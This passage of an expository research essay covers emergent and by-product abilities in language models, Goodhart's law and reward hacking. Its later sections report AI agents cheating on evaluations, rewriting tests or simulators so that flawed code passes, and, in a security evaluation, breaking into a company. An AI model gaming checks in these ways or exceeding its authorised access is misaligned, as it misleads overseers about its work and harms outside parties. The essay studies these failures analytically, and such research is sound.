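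A rival explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on security tasks. This is a conjecture made without inside information. Security tasks would suit such training because a computer can check whether an attack worked much more easily than it can devise one, there is plenty of software to practise on, and Anthropic already had isolated test systems for training models to program. The model's gains were also very large in security, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas. RL on a particular kind of task tends to produce such uneven gains, whereas a larger pretrained model usually improves more evenly.

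Anthropic's explanation can account for some of this unevenness. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding in detail how a program fails, so training on ordinary programming could improve both. An exploit also has many steps that must all work, so, as with the 20-step problem, a modest improvement on each step can turn near-total failure into frequent success. Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them, so it may have been missing only the last few steps.

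The word "explicitly" is also imprecise. A developer could reward a model for repairing security flaws, or for reproducing a reported crash in order to fix it, and truthfully say it had not explicitly trained the model to attack anything. Any resulting skill at attacking software would be a by-product in a much weaker sense than if the model had practised only on ordinary software.

Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how many of its training tasks involved security and whether any reward depended on finding or exploiting a flaw. Results from different points in training would also help. Epoch AI points out that Mythos Preview exists in two versions, an early one that was about as good at security as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a much stronger one from April. If Anthropic added security tasks between the two, that would be evidence for direct training, whereas if it added only ordinary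 programming tasks, its own account would be much more convincing.

The most decisive comparison would be to train two copies of a model in the same way, but give only one of them security tasks to practise. Only Anthropic could run this at full scale. Other researchers could try it with a smaller open model. That would show whether ordinary programming practice can have this effect, but not whether it did at Anthropic.

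### Reading and editing another model's weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and three collaborators claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and edit the *weights*, or parameters, of other neural networks. Engineers normally let a training procedure set these numbers, because people can understand very little by looking at them. They reported that Astra could tell from a small network's weights which game it had learned to play, and could also write a working game-playing network from scratch.

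In their most widely reported result, Astra changed 131,072 of the roughly 800 million weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The Russian-language article *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) explains that the model had been repeating itself until it reached its length limit. Before the change, 93 per cent of its answers reached that limit, and afterwards 33.1 per cent did. Astra had used a programming environment to study the model's answers to practice problems. The same approach produced no significant gain in Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely got stuck in loops. Astra seems to have removed a fault that stopped Qwen from using mathematical ability it already had.

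Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University who was not involved in the work, told the Hindustan Times that Astra probably had these abilities only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. If so, the abilities would be by-products only in a weak sense, or not at all if OpenAI chose that material to teach them to Astra.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated some of the experiments. Astra wrote three networks to play the video game Breakout, which scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original report. To test whether Astra was recalling a network from its training text, they asked it to write networks for two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored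 almost nothing on these, but the networks it wrote for the new versions averaged 515.

That rules out simple copying of a stored network, but not practice on similar tasks, which is closer to what Barez suggested. Outsiders reported the ability before OpenAI did, which suggests that OpenAI may not have been aiming at it. Astra also splits text into tokens the same way as two earlier OpenAI models, which hints that OpenAI further trained an existing base model rather than pretraining a new one. Goworek and colleagues think RL on programming is a likely cause, but they also say that newer models' training may have included more research on the inside of networks, or even similar tasks.

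Astra writes networks in a way that fits the programming explanation. It works out a strategy that could be a short program, then translates it into weights. Its original Breakout network uses only 815 of 20,486 available weights, and two models independently turned it back into Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations tested. Earlier models could write good programs for these games about a generation before they could write good networks. The method works badly where no simple program exists. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for matching each image to the average image of each digit and 97 per cent for a trained network.

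A model's ability to read weights seems to depend more heavily on what it has already seen. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on small networks that classify images. Claude correctly recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures of animals and vehicles, but gave the same answer for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. Ahmed then rearranged the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network. Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it got every class name wrong because it had assumed the standard order from memory.

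*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested models on a broader set of 42 tasks and found similar limits. The best models could read small networks and write simple control programs as weights, but they could not reliably repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. The tests included Opus 5.5 and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, but not Astra. Astra's discovery of the loop in Qwen may therefore reflect the simplicity of that fault and Astra's skill with programming tools more than a general ability to edit language models.

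## Whether abilities appear suddenly

Claude Opus 4.6 almost never turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits, while Claude Mythos Preview succeeded many times. If abilities often appear this abruptly, developers may not know what a model can do until they have built it. The claim that abilities often appear abruptly comes mainly from Wei and colleagues, who collected examples from several families of language models in 2022.

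In a typical example, accuracy stays near chance while training compute grows many times over, then rises well above chance in the next model or two.

| Task | Model family | Size at which the ability appeared (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Gaining from written working on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion |
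| Answering truthfully when a common falsehood is tempting | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

The size at which an ability appears varies between models. LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion parameters for arithmetic that GPT-3 began to manage with 13 billion. On 14 other tasks, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, although the full GPT-3 did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data.

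The word-meaning task shows how hard it was to tell why a model failed. When GPT-3 did no better than chance, OpenAI suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later succeeded with the same general design and much more training.

### The effect of the scoring rule

Wei and colleagues noticed that on six of these tasks, small models gave the right answers more probability as they grew, even while their scores stayed flat. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generalised from this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that many jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

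Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

Marking each step of a task would show steady progress, while marking only the final answer would show almost none and then a jump. Small tests exaggerate the apparent jump. A model that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions and looking completely unable to do the task.

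Scores on multiple-choice tests can also jump, even though the answers don't involve several steps, because these tests usually count only the option to which the model gives the highest probability. If the right option's probability rises from 30 to 36 per cent while that of the most likely wrong option falls from 35 to 33, the score for that question goes from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, but when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, the improvement looked smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. That figure would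 be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two rules.

Researchers have even produced an apparent jump on purpose. As small networks grew, they got steadily better at reconstructing pictures, but they seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff.

The same arithmetic explains part of GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, from under 1 per cent to 8 per cent and then 80 per cent. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, the accuracy on each digit would have risen from at most 22 per cent to 43 per cent and then 93 per cent. This rise is much more gradual, especially since the last model was 13 times as large as the one before it, but going from 43 to 93 per cent is still a big improvement.

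### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities of language models are mirages, but say they don't rule out emergent abilities altogether. Berti and colleagues think even this limited claim goes too far for arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 may have only one token wrong, but the right answer is 9724, so it is off by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on a logarithmic scale when adding more test questions, which makes a rise from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent look gradual.

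Part of this disagreement is about what "jump" means. A curve can follow a simple formula exactly and still be very steep. The rise would have surprised someone who had seen only the small models' test scores, even though anyone who knew the formula could have predicted it.

All-or-nothing scoring also often measures what users care about. A program that fails to run is of little use even if 95 per cent of its lines are correct. In the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed only moderately more steps on average than Opus 4.6, but it was the first model to complete the whole attack, and a real company would care far more about that than about the average.

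Some jumps in performance have persisted when researchers gave partial credit. One example is French-to-English translation, but the evidence is weak because the translations were scored with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that BLEU can change sharply when a model's error rate changes only slightly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They tested models on two large multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese, and still found sudden improvements when they measured how much probability the models gave to the right option rather than whether they ranked it first.

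### Thresholds in training loss

Du and colleagues compared the scores with pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text, instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested each at many points during training. Models with the same loss did about equally well on the tests, whatever their size. On the two exams and on school maths problems, scores stayed near the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, then began to rise.

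Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This explains why large models get an ability first, since they usually reach a lower loss. It also explains why size is an unreliable guide to which models have the ability, since a smaller model with more training can reach the same loss. It doesn't explain why an ability appears at a particular loss.

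Loss doesn't fully predict a model's abilities either. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who trained Meta's Llama 2 further to adapt it to Basque. They trained one version on Basque text alone and another on Basque with 20 per cent English mixed in. Both versions ended up predicting Basque text almost equally well, but the mixed version's test scores jumped by eight percentage points between 2,000 and 4,000 updates, while the other's showed no such jump. Without English, the model had quickly lost its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which the tests required but the loss on Basque text didn't reflect.

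### How a jump could happen

Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed one mechanism in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that predicting text depends on very many separate skills, that a network either has or lacks each one, and that networks learn the most frequently used skills first. If a few skills are common and most are rare, the many small jumps from learning individual skills can add up to a smooth fall in the loss.

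Suppose the *k*th most common skill reduces the loss by an amount proportional to 1/*k*². After a network has learned the first *n* skills, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, which falls smoothly as *n* grows. Learning the 500th skill reduces the remaining loss by only 0.2 per cent. But if a task requires skills 3, 40 and 500, the network can't do it until it learns the 500th, so the ability appears suddenly with no noticeable change in the overall loss.

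Michaud and colleagues saw this pattern in small networks trained on many artificial tasks. The networks learned each task suddenly, but their average loss fell smoothly. In language models, however, the loss dropped abruptly on some tokens and gradually on others. It is also unclear whether real abilities divide neatly into separate skills.

An experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), also described by Berti and colleagues, supports the idea that networks learn rare material later. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up too small a share, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, it began to learn them. A similar threshold appeared as the model got larger. Gu and colleagues argue that a network has limited capacity and training uses it for whatever reduces the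 loss most, so the network learns the biographies only when they are common enough or it has spare capacity. The transitions also appeared in the loss, so they cannot be a product of the scoring rule.

Averages can hide progress as well. Wu and Lo, in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell before rising, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. Suppose four models of increasing size score 40, 50, 45 and 65 per cent on the easy half of a test, and 25, 15, 20 and 40 per cent on the hard half. Their overall scores are 32.5, 32.5, 32.5 and 52.5 per cent. Judged by the overall scores, the improvement seems to come suddenly with the fourth model, although scores on both halves changed with each increase in size.

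### Grokking

A network of fixed size can also improve suddenly during training. In 2022, Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps round like a clock with 97 hours, so that 60 + 50 = 13, and held back some problems for testing. In one case, the network got nearly all its training problems right within 1,000 updates but needed close to a million to do as well on the test problems. The researchers called this delayed improvement *grokking*.

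A network trained on modular addition at first memorises its training examples, which doesn't help with new ones. Later it learns a method that works for all of them. Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed such a network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* and found that the general method had been forming gradually, well before the test score rose. The score jumped suddenly when training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general method.

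Grokking may be less common in large language models because they see much of their text only a few times and cannot memorise all of it. But researchers have produced it with more realistic material, including questions that require combining several facts. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several smooth measures at once, including word length and vocabulary.

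### Luck in training

Training starts from random numbers, so two networks with the same design and data can turn out differently. Researchers rarely see this in large models because training one more than once costs too much. Berti and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues instead trained 200 to 250 small networks of each size on counting and addition.

Near the size where the ability appeared, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The proportion in the successful group rose smoothly with size. Suppose successful networks score 90 per cent and unsuccessful ones 10 per cent, and the chance of success rises from 30 to 45 to 60 per cent over three sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 34 to 46 to 58 per cent, but the median score jumps from 10 to 90. A laboratory that trains one network of each size could see a jump at almost any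 point, depending on luck.

Zhao and colleagues found signs of the same split in language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after resetting part of each model and training it again 80 times. The split remained when they used a continuous score. This suggests both sides of the dispute were partly right, since a single training run can really jump while the odds of success change gradually.

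Looking at many models at once also reduces the influence of luck. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of public models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any benchmark. But these models differ in design and data as well as size. If each family jumped at a different size, the average over all of them would still rise gradually.

### Forecasting new abilities

If small models succeed very rarely rather than never, researchers can measure those rare successes and extrapolate to larger models. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model keep trying a problem until it succeeds. A model that needs about 10,000 attempts has a success rate of roughly 0.01 per cent, which an ordinary test would record as zero. Before training a larger model, they used such measurements from small models to predict how well it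 would write programs.

Snell and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), instead gave small models extra training on the task itself. The ability then appeared in smaller models than usual, and with more extra training it appeared in even smaller ones. By following this trend back to no extra training, they could sometimes predict whether a model without it would have the ability when trained with up to four times as much computing power. This is useful but does not predict very far ahead. PaLM, which succeeded at the word-meaning task, used about eight times as much computing power as GPT-3.

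Both methods require somebody to choose the task first. They can help predict when models will be able to write a particular kind of program, but they can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. This limitation matters especially for by-products, since nobody was trying to produce them.

### OpenAI's measurements

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, these correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once the loss fell below 0.8.

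For more than a year, OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems. According to Pachocki, "groundbreaking results" began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. A problem counts as solved only when the whole proof works, so the ten-step arithmetic may apply here too. Earlier models could have been getting more and more of each proof right before the apparent jump. Grading their partial attempts would help to settle this.

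In the post, Pachocki says it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. He expects more major abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. So a company with detailed records of its own training could follow the loss closely without knowing which abilities would appear as it fell. His forecast is hard to prove wrong because he doesn't name any ability.

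The figures don't show that loss alone determines what a model can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training and the shift to reasoning models. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning before answering greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its loss. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which could distort the comparison. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objects that different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable.

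### Sudden abilities and by-products

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell reserve "emergence" for abilities that rest on a new, compressed internal description, and they think the shape of a test curve can't establish whether an ability is emergent. When simple molecules form a crystal, the order comes from how the molecules interact. By contrast, a language model learns from text that already contains a great deal of structure, so an impressive result may reflect that structure. They therefore want evidence from inside the network, such as a simpler mechanism that it uses across different kinds of task.

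Researchers have found a few such mechanisms. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Yang and colleagues (2025) of how models continue patterns such as ABA with unfamiliar words. Models with 2 to 72 billion parameters turned the words into abstract symbols, found the pattern in the symbols and turned the result back into a word. The four versions of GPT-2 lacked a robust form of the first step and did poorly. This is stronger evidence of a real change than a jump in a score, though GPT-2 was also older and had different training data.

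A mechanism can also appear without a sudden jump. Dong and colleagues found that before a model writes the first word of an answer, its activations already contain information about the whole answer, such as its length and number of reasoning steps. Even models with 1.5 billion parameters had this information, and it improved only slightly with size. Nobody trained the models to plan, so this seems to be a by-product that developed gradually.

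Whether an ability appears suddenly doesn't determine whether it is a by-product. In grokking, the networks trained on clock arithmetic improved suddenly, but arithmetic was their objective from the start. GPT-3's addition was a by-product of predicting text, though it may have improved quite smoothly, digit by digit. Even if the scoring rule explained every jump that Wei and colleagues found, it wouldn't follow that anyone had aimed at the abilities.

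## How a proxy comes apart from its intended goal

Training can give a system an impressive ability that is no use to the people who trained it, as with box surfing in hide-and-seek. People usually call such failures examples of Goodhart's law, but the term covers several problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Four forms of the law

Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines them more precisely.

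The *regressional* form occurs because the proxy is an imperfect measure. Height helps in basketball, but a coach who recruited the tallest young man in the city would probably not get the best player. Selecting strongly for height also selects for people whose height exceeds their talent. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this isn't really Goodhart's law. That seems fair, since Goodhart was writing about links that break down when people act on them, and the link between height and skill stays as strong as it was.

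In the *extremal* form, the link between the proxy and the goal fails outside the range where people observed it. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its highest readings are a poor guide to the damage the wind does.

The *causal* form occurs when somebody raises the proxy without affecting the goal. Basketball players tend to be tall, but taking up basketball doesn't make anyone taller. A teacher who changes pupils' marks raises their results without teaching them anything. The problem doesn't arise when people only use the proxy to choose between existing options. A university that selects applicants by exam results, for example, doesn't alter those results.

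In the *adversarial* form, people exploit the proxy for their own ends. A young player might lie about his height to get recruited. In a well-known story, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

### When high scores are mostly error

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error. Value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. An option that scores 4 then has an expected value of 2. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the score. More generally, for normal distributions with mean 0,

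expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

With an error variance of 3, for example, an option that scores 4 has an expected value of only 1.

The score overstates the value, but the option with the highest score is still the best choice because expected value rises with the score. *Embedded Agency* describes this as probably the easiest form of Goodhart's law to deal with, since anyone who knows the two variances can correct the estimate.

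This changes when very large errors are common. Suppose the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which also has a single central peak but produces extreme numbers far more often:

| Score | Expected value with normal errors | Expected value with Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

A true value of 10 is almost impossible, but an error above 10 has a probability of about 3 per cent, so a score of 10 is nearly all error. An option with a moderate score is now a better choice than one with an extreme score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when large errors are sufficiently more common than large true values, a higher score can go with a lower true value among the top-scoring options.

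Errors of this kind, which statisticians call heavy-tailed, can also defeat a standard safeguard in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually add a penalty based on how far the language model has moved from its starting version, measured by the *KL divergence*. This is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers, and it is zero if the two models are identical.

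*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model trained with a KL penalty can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. For example, suppose the probability that the starting model's answer gets a reward above *r* is 1/*r*², so one answer in a trillion gets more than a million. If training raises that to one in a thousand, the average reward rises by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02. The other 99.9 per cent of answers are no better than before.

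Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, such as when they are normally distributed, relaxing the penalty can make the best model arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, so the failure caused by heavy-tailed errors may not affect current RLHF much. They warn that future sources of reward could be different. The reward from a pass-or-fail software test can't be heavy-tailed, because it never exceeds 1, but a program that cheats the test still gets the full reward.

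### Proxies that cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse et al. (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

This condition is so strict that even a very good proxy can be hackable. Suppose a cleaning robot divides its day between sweeping, dusting and standing idle. Sweeping and dusting are equally valuable, so the true reward is the share of the day it spends on either. The proxy reward is 1 for a full day of sweeping and 0.9 for a full day of dusting. If the robot switched from dusting all day to sweeping for 95 per cent of the day and idling for the rest, its proxy reward would rise from 0.9 to 0.95, but its true reward would fall from 1 to 0.95.

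Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every proxy has this weakness if the agent can follow any policy, including ones that choose actions at random. The agent can then adjust how often it takes each action by any amount, so it can nearly always give up some true reward for a little more proxy reward. The only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and cases where either reward is constant. A constant proxy is useless because it gives the agent nothing to optimise.

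Limiting the agent's choices helps prevent reward hacking. If the robot has to spend the whole day on one activity, switching activities can't raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the agent has only a finite set of policies. But a designer who doesn't know the true reward may be unable to identify them.

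The definition also rules out proxies that would work well in practice. A robot that fully maximised the cleaning proxy would sweep all day and earn the full true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a looser definition based on a starting policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if maximising it earns less true reward than the starting policy does. The cleaning proxy is therefore not hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to correct a proxy with feedback and proves that, under certain assumptions, the corrected proxy is not hackable either. Meeting this definition guarantees only that optimising the proxy won't leave people worse off than they were under the starting policy.

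### The rise and fall of true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward changes as training raises a proxy reward. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised language models against these proxies and recorded the gold model's scores.

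The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the results for RL fitted

change in gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data used to train it. They also tested a simpler method, in which the model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Those results fitted *d*(α − β*d*), with different constants.

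With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the RL formula gives a maximum gain of about 1.8 at a KL divergence of 20. The gain falls to zero at a divergence of 148, and beyond that the model is worse than when it started. Whatever the values of α and β, the gain reaches zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaked.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to show how a proxy can diverge from its goal. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no more informative. They didn't expect to see the adversarial form, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They advised caution in applying the curves to stronger models. The gold model was itself only a proxy for what people want.

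Some newer methods train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for length didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse. The RL formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in *d*, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the curve.

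True performance may also fall almost from the start. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on yes-or-no legal questions using GRPO. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. These are the results on 320 test questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
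| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it gave one | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The model did so badly mainly because it stopped giving answers. It had to end each response with "Yes" or "No", but responses were limited to 256 tokens and the reward kept rising for lengths beyond that. By the end of training, the model was using all 256 tokens before it reached an answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether it had also learned to avoid committing to one. Testing it with a higher limit would help to settle this.

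The model may have kept whatever legal ability it had, since about two-thirds of the answers it gave were correct. But that figure comes from only about 35 answers, and on a smaller test the trained model got one of five right. The study used one model and one training run, and its reward was an extreme case of rewarding one task and ignoring another, like the garage's bonus for repairs.

Training included a KL penalty, but it didn't prevent the collapse. On the smaller test, accuracy had already fallen from 50 to 33 per cent between the 15th and 45th updates, while the KL divergence was still below 0.01. A small distance from the starting model therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still performs its task well.

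### A theorem about very capable agents

In these experiments, optimising a flawed proxy harder eventually made the results worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that with a capable enough agent the results could become catastrophic. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes rather than individual actions. The designer fixes a proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

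Catastrophe can be defined by comparing two agents. The first knows nothing about the world or what the designer wants. An untrained robot, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves the world much as it was. The second understands the world completely but maximises an arbitrary reward, so it might rearrange everything in ways that people would find worthless. A catastrophe is any result worse than some threshold between these two outcomes, so an agent would generally need skill to cause one.

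Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The proxy improves, but the risk of a disastrous blackout rises. The designers could forbid this trick if they thought of it, but there may be far too many such tricks to list.

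The theorem turns this into a minimum amount of information. To keep the agent above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

*D*/*p*

bits of information about what the designer wants. *D* is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. To find *p*, take the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and use the outcome for which this chance is highest. If *p* is one in a million, the designer needs in effect a list of about a million safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

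Nobody knows the numbers that determine how demanding this minimum is. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the figure the theorem uses for an agent with an arbitrary reward is 0.001. *D* is then about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the minimum is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, and many collections of human preferences contain more than that. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive total by supposing that it might take terabytes to specify a single outcome. Meeting the minimum also wouldn't guarantee safety.

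The theorem only partly fits current training, because it assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. Real reward models generalise. A model that learns that a blackout in one town is bad will probably rate a blackout in the next town badly too. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That is plausible for narrow groups, but if one group were as broad as "the grid keeps running normally", a capable agent could nearly always achieve some outcome in it. *p* would then be close to 1, and the minimum would shrink to a few bits.

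The agent in the theorem also finds the best possible policy for a fixed objective. Developers stop training long before a model reaches that point, and they revise a reward when they see it going wrong. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a model whose parameters are fixed after release isn't explicitly optimising its training objective. They leave open whether it might behave as though it were, and whether updating the objective would prevent catastrophe. The theorem therefore supports worries about extremely capable agents with fixed objectives better than it supports any forecast about present systems.

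They also prove a more encouraging result for limited agents, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can provide, there is a proxy and a level of optimisation with which an agent does better than one that knows nothing. This fits the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves. But the proof shows only that such a level exists. It doesn't show how to find it or how much better the agent would do.

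### Measures of ability are proxies too

A benchmark score is a proxy for ability, so a model can raise its score without having the ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

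Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as failure may underrate the model, which may have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, so the treatment of cheating matters more than many differences between models. Tests can also cause harm outside the lab, as in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

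Automatic checks don't remove the problem, because they reward faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer and can be open to tampering. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a coding agent may rewrite its tests instead of fixing the program. It attributes such failures to the information lost when developers reduce complicated human aims to a simple score. This describes the problem well, but it doesn't predict which proxies will fail badly, because nearly all of them lose information.

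Even a measure that researchers design to detect reward hacking can stop working. Sahoo and Shenk built a score for how much a response merely looked like legal expertise, but it depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every response was close to the maximum, so the score no longer distinguished good responses from bad ones. They also checked whether citations had a plausible form, which can't confirm that a case exists without looking it up. All 12 case names they extracted from the trained model's responses on the smaller test passed this check, including *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times.

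### Keeping a proxy useful

The simplest precaution is to optimise less, either by stopping training early or by penalising distance from the starting model. The rise in true reward before it falls suggests that moderate optimisation of a proxy can help a lot. But to find where true reward peaks, developers must be able to measure it, at least on a sample. They also give up any further ability that more training would have produced.

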